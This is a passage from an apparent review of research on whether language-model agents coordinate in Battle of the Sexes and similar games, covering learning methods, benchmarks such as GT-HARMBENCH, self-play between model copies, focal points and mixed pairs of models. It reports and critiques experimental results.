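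- **The truth is on the list.** Each agent's list is finite and includes its partner's actual strategy, to which the agent gives some probability from the start.
- **Play reveals enough.** The agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the true strategy, or on others that would give every plan the same payoff.
- **The agent follows through.** It actually carries out the plan it selects.
- **The game is suitable.** At least one player can do as well by committing to an action, and letting the other respond in their own interest, as that player could if the other were simply trying to hold their payoff down. Battle of the Sexes passes easily, because player 1 gets 10 by committing to Bach, well above the 4.1 to which a hostile partner could hold it.

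Kang argues that a partner who is also learning can still be assumed to have one true strategy. The learner's choices change as the history grows, but a fixed rule determines what it does after any possible history.

That answer makes the first assumption very demanding, because the list must then contain the partner's entire learning rule. None of the eight listed strategies is a learning rule. Kang supposes that the partner already follows one of the eight patterns when checking that the list meets the theorem's assumptions, but two agents that are still learning about each other might do something else. A partner who chose Stravinsky, Stravinsky and then Bach, for example, would match none of the eight.

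The theorem also does not solve the selection problem, because every fixed schedule of meetings satisfies it. It sets no limit on how many rounds the players need.

### Tests with Qwen

Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, after which every round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Each condition had 20 runs, and only rounds 190 to 200 counted towards the scores.

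The experiment compared three ways of choosing. In direct choice, the model named an option with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off. In social chain-of-thought prompting, the model also predicted its partner's next move. In posterior sampling, the model named a strategy that its partner might be following, and an ordinary program then simulated the possible plans and selected the action. All three methods gave the model the same list of strategies and the same history.

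Kang first measured how often the players met at the same concert, counting either concert as an equilibrium. For a stricter test, Kang described one cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each agent to strongly expect its partner to follow it. The score was the share of rounds in which both players made the choices the pattern required.

In another experiment, the agents did not know the payoffs. After each round an agent saw only its own payoff, with random noise added. For posterior sampling, a program kept track of which payoff tables fit these observations, sampled one, and used it to compare plans. The program used nine possible values for each of the four outcomes, giving 6,561 tables, which always included the true one.

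| Battle of the Sexes | Direct choice | Social chain-of-thought | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs: any equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Known payoffs: target pattern | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Unknown payoffs: any equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown payoffs: target pattern | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |

All three methods produced perfect coordination by the end, even when the model chose without reasoning first. This doesn't show how quickly the players reached it. Akata and colleagues' games lasted only ten rounds, which is too short for a pair that needs 100 rounds to coordinate.

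Kang interprets the scores for the target pattern as evidence that agents need to reason about future rounds to sustain cooperation. That explanation is plausible for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the three methods scored 0%, 0% and 99.5% with known payoffs, but it fits Battle of the Sexes poorly. If the partner follows one of the eight fixed patterns, the best plan is always to match the partner's next move, so simulating later rounds adds nothing. (Kang notes that the list used in the experiments could be longer than the one in the proof.)

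The zeros do not show a failure to coordinate either, because in the games with unknown payoffs, the pairs that used direct choice or social chain-of-thought prompting met in every scored round, though never in the way the target required. Kang describes both a fixed meeting place and turn-taking as possible targets for this game but does not specify which one the prompt used. If it was turn-taking, a pair that always met at the same concert would have matched the target in five or six of the 11 scored rounds. A score of zero therefore means either that the target was a fixed concert and every pair settled on the other one, or that the target was turn-taking and every pair took turns in the opposite order.

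The 100% score for posterior sampling shows that the agents followed the pattern in the prompt but, for the same reason, is not clear evidence that they learned to take turns. The method makes the pattern easy to follow, because the prompt specifies which strategy to expect, the model names it, and the program calculates the best reply. Kang accepts part of this point and describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a given pattern once they have favourable beliefs about their partner.

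Posterior sampling was less reliable when the agents did not know the payoffs. The players still met in all 220 scored rounds, but in 47 they met at a different concert from the one the target required.

Self-play made coordination easier in every condition. Both players used the same model, had the same list of strategies and, in the tests of a target pattern, were told to expect the same pattern. Agents from different developers might not share any of these. If each agent went to its own favourite concert and expected the other to join it, they could both insist, then both switch, and keep missing each other until random sampling led only one of them to switch, so chance would decide which agent got its favourite.

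## Language models in a single round without communication

Two players who meet once and cannot talk must choose using only the description of the game. Neither can learn from the other's past behaviour or offer to give way in a later round. This is especially hard for two copies of the same model, because whatever inclines one copy to insist on its preferred outcome also inclines the other to insist on its own.

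Suppose a copy insists with probability *p*, whichever player it is. Two copies meet only if one insists and the other yields, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Each copy insists | The copies meet |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| 85% of the time | 26% |
| Half the time | 50% |
| Never | 0% |

No value of *p* gives more than 50%. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version. If *N* agents draw independently from the same probabilities over *K* options, the chance that they all choose different options is at most

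(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*),

which is one half for two agents and two options. Choosing the same option has no such limit. In Battle of the Sexes the players have to choose the same concert, but one must insist and the other must yield, so copies that treat the two roles alike can do no better than a pair of coin tossers.

Copies of the same model can meet more than 50% of the time only if a cue leads them to act differently in the two roles. In the running example, they could both go to player 1's favourite, to the concert listed first, or to the one that comes first in the alphabet. All three rules select Bach, so meeting there would not show which rule the pair had used, and player 2 would get the smaller payoff every time. Both players must also see the same cue. If each player's instructions list that player's own favourite first, "choose the first option" sends them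 to different concerts.

Agents can have a cue for coordinating and still fail to use it. Yuan and colleagues had pairs of agents collect coloured balls without exchanging messages, and two agents that reached for the same ball got nothing. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names did not settle which balls belonged to whom. At a temperature of 0, no pair finished the task with or without the names. The researchers then asked each agent to work out whether the task required splitting up or acting together, and which part went with its role. Across all the ball-collecting and similar tasks, agents given this prompt succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents asked to predict their partners. But these agents shared a goal and had several steps to recover from a collision.

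### Battle of the Sexes in high-stakes stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. They produced the stories in three steps, each using GPT-5.1.

1. **Matching risks to games.** GPT-5.1 read 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI, and classified 604 as strategic interactions between several parties. It matched each of these to every game that seemed to fit, out of six two-by-two games. The average was three games per risk.
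2. **Writing.** For each of the resulting 1,816 pairings, it wrote the situation from each player's point of view and assigned payoffs. The stories describe the consequences in words, without the numbers or any game theory terms.
3. **Filtering.** It graded each story for realism and for how well it fitted its game. The researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

This left 141 Battle of the Sexes stories. As a check, two members of the research team read 30 stories, five per game, and tried to identify the game from the text alone. They agreed on 26. This is reassuring, but the check included only five of the 141 Battle of the Sexes stories, and the same model wrote and graded all the stories.

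Each model read the two sides of a story separately and recommended an action for each player. In Battle of the Sexes, the two recommendations produced the best joint result in an average of 47% of stories, tied with the Prisoner's Dilemma for the lowest of the six games. Counting every match, including those with a lower total payoff, raises the figure to 49%, just below the 50% expected if both players tossed coins.

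Scores varied widely between models. Two players choosing by coin toss would score between about 42% and 58% on the 141 stories 95% of the time. Eight of the 15 models fell within that range and five fell below it. Only Claude 4.5 Opus (68%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (66%) scored above it. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not describe current models.

Copies that treat both roles alike can beat 50% only by luck, so the Claude models must have responded to something in the stories that distinguished the two roles. Cobben and colleagues also ran the games without the stories, showing only a payoff table with options called "Action A" and "Action B". The next table compares the two versions for some of the models.

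| Model | With the story | Payoff table only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 94% |

The Claude models succeeded with the story but scored only 11% without it, which means that the two copies nearly always both insisted or both yielded. Insisting is more likely, since most models also defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when given only the payoff tables. The stories may have helped by making one option look safer or more established to both copies, but the experiment does not show which details mattered.

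Llama 3.2 3B did far better in Battle of the Sexes with only the payoff table than with the story, apparently because it picked the same label regardless of the payoffs. Two copies that do this coordinate almost perfectly without considering what either player prefers. This would also explain why, with only the table, the model matched in every pure coordination game, defected against itself in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and chose badly in every game where one option was plainly best for both players.

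### Suggested actions and exchanged messages

Cobben and colleagues tried five ways to improve results in six of the models, each by adding a passage to the prompt. Some passages said that the other party intended to take a certain action, had signed a contract to take it, or would pay the model for taking a certain action. Others described penalties for breaking an agreement, or a mediator who recommended an action.

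The researchers always took the suggested action from the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over their worst payoffs. These prompts therefore test whether models follow suggestions that are already coordinated, rather than whether they can agree on an outcome themselves. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the two concerts tie on this measure, so something else has to decide which player gets the larger payoff.

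The mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint results by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, while contracts added 3 points. These figures pool all six games, though a promise has different effects in each. In Chicken, models told that the other driver would swerve often drove straight. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. In Battle of the Sexes, a player who believes the other's promise about what they will choose does best to go along with it, so the pooled figures may understate how much promises help there.

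Letting models write their own messages has not reliably helped in this game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with payoffs of 10 and 7 and both players sending a message before choosing. Llama 4 earned at least as much with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but in English and Arabic it often did slightly better without them, especially in single-round games. The researchers ran each version only ten times and the results varied widely, so none of these differences is reliable, and both models are now old. Two-way messages had helped people only modestly in the 1989 experiment.

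### Copies that know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its counterpart was a copy of the same model. Each copy received the payoff table and an instruction to maximise its own reward, then gave a probability for each option. The two copies played a single round and could not communicate.

The researchers compared each pair's joint payoff with a baseline from game theory, using the score

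(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if it is lower.

Here *a* is the pair's joint payoff, and *O* and *W* are the best and worst possible joint payoffs. The baseline *N* is the joint payoff in a symmetric equilibrium, where both players follow the same strategy. If there are several such equilibria, the researchers used the one with the lowest joint payoff. In the running example, this is the mixed equilibrium, with a joint payoff of about 8.2.

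| What the two copies do | Joint payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always meet | 17 | 1 |
| Each toss their own coin | 8.5 | 0.03 |
| Play the mixed equilibrium | 8.2 | 0 |
| Both insist, or both yield | 0 | −1 |

Copies that treat the two roles alike cannot average more than 0.03 with these payoffs, so a clearly positive score is evidence that they used some difference between the players.

The two hosted models, which their developers run and offer online, did well overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven scored types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included Battle of the Sexes. In the running example, a score in that lower range would mean meeting in roughly three-quarters of rounds.

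The 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much smaller and less consistent. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt and in a game about contributing to a shared benefit. In Battle of the Sexes, some open-weight models scored far below the baseline. The lowest score the paper discusses, −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B, would correspond to meeting about 6% of the time in the running example. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

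Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each game requires. Players who reason identically reach the best joint result when it requires them both to do the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model playing a copy of itself can reason that its partner will make the same choice, and that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In Battle of the Sexes, the same reasoning leaves the model choosing between both players insisting on their own preference and both yielding, and it gets nothing either way.

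The researchers addressed the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so both copies could have broken the tie by choosing Player 1's favourite, although the researchers say the copies had no player number or outside signal to use. The weaker models therefore seem to have failed because they didn't use the player numbers. The instruction to maximise their own reward may also have encouraged them to insist on their own favourites.

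It is less clear how the successful models coordinated. The researchers rotated the option labels so that a preference for the first option would not pass for coordination. But if both copies saw the same rotated list, they would still match every time by choosing the first option. The study also has no comparison group of models that did not know they were playing a copy of themselves, so it cannot show whether this knowledge helped.

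### When one division stands out

People often solve coordination problems by choosing whatever stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested this in a game with conflicting interests called the Bargaining Table. A nine-by-nine board holds several disks and two squares, one belonging to a blue player and the other to an orange player. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to itself or the other player. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

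Each disk is a Battle of the Sexes in which the player who yields gets nothing. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign five disks to the two players, and all of them are equilibria. An obvious one gives each disk to the nearer player.

The human choices came from an earlier experiment with 93 university students. Aharon and colleagues combined them with the choices of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and of simple programs. In the table, a greedy player claims every disk. The final column follows from the payoffs. Two greedy players contest every disk and lose 20.8 points each, so the disks must be worth 104 points in total.

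| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Total | Value contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30% |
| Nearest-player rule | Person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 26% |
| Greedy | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 53% |
| Greedy | Greedy | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 | 100% |

Replacing one of the people with GPT-oss-120B raised both players' scores, but the simple nearest-player rule did better. The greedy program earned more than the model because people conceded almost half the value to it, but its partner ended up with a loss.

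GPT-oss-120B's behaviour did not depend much on how the researchers described its aim. It averaged 27.3 points when they told it to maximise its own payoff and 28.5 when they did not. More reasoning did not reliably raise its score either.

This game gives players more help than the concert game does. Both players can see the distances, and some disks lie closer to one player and some to the other, so using distance as a cue can give each player a share. The concert game has only one choice, between two concerts, so following a salient option gives one player the whole advantage.

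Models and people may also differ in which option stands out to them. In one of the paper's coordination games without conflict, players had to choose the same time from a list of five. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to think about what people in the city in the scenario would like to do, they chose Saturday night almost every time.

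### Competing cues and mixed pairs

When cues point to different answers, players have to follow the same cue to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), using games where the players share all rewards. In one game, players could match on a lever with a slightly higher payoff of 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow, and either rule works if both players follow it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

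A model may not recognise that its own convention is arbitrary. In another of their games, one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching on a light. Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as meaning cat and GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning dog, and each described its choice as the usual or natural one. The first player could instead pay to remove the wall between them, so that the second could see the animal. GPT-5.2 did this about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and almost always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, which made the signal useless. Knowing that its partner is a copy can therefore make a model confident in a shared convention that does not exist.

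As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all agents a written rule to avoid arbitrary conventions and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. The rule reduced failures for GPT-5.2 in five of nine tasks. It would not help in the symmetric Battle of the Sexes, though, because a convention of going to player 1's favourite could always be reversed to favour player 2. The players have no safe option, so they need an arbitrary convention, which the rule forbids.

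The order of options is the easiest cue to test. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled it in their pure coordination games, models' coordination rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points, from 85%. The rate fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so they must have relied mainly on something else. The two versions of Battle of the Sexes that Affonso used do not rule out label bias, because two copies of a model that always chooses option A would match in both. A better check would show each player the options in a different order. Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order is no more dependable than the order of presentation, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

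Pairing different models shows how much a model's success depends on playing with a copy of itself. Cobben and colleagues formed these mixed pairs by recombining existing answers, which is valid because no model had any information about its partner. Mixing lowered joint results by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by about 7 in both the Stag Hunt and pure coordination, but raised them by 6 in Battle of the Sexes.

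The researchers' explanation is that mixing models prevents both players from insisting in the same way. Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet did worse with mixing, losing 9 and 10 points, which suggests that they had relied partly on cues that other models respond to differently. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano, which had done poorly with their own copies, gained 22 and 21 points.

A higher meeting rate can also hide an unequal result. Suppose one model insists 85% of the time and another 15%. Each would meet a copy of itself in 26% of rounds, but the two would meet each other in 75%. In 97% of those meetings, the more insistent model would get its favourite.
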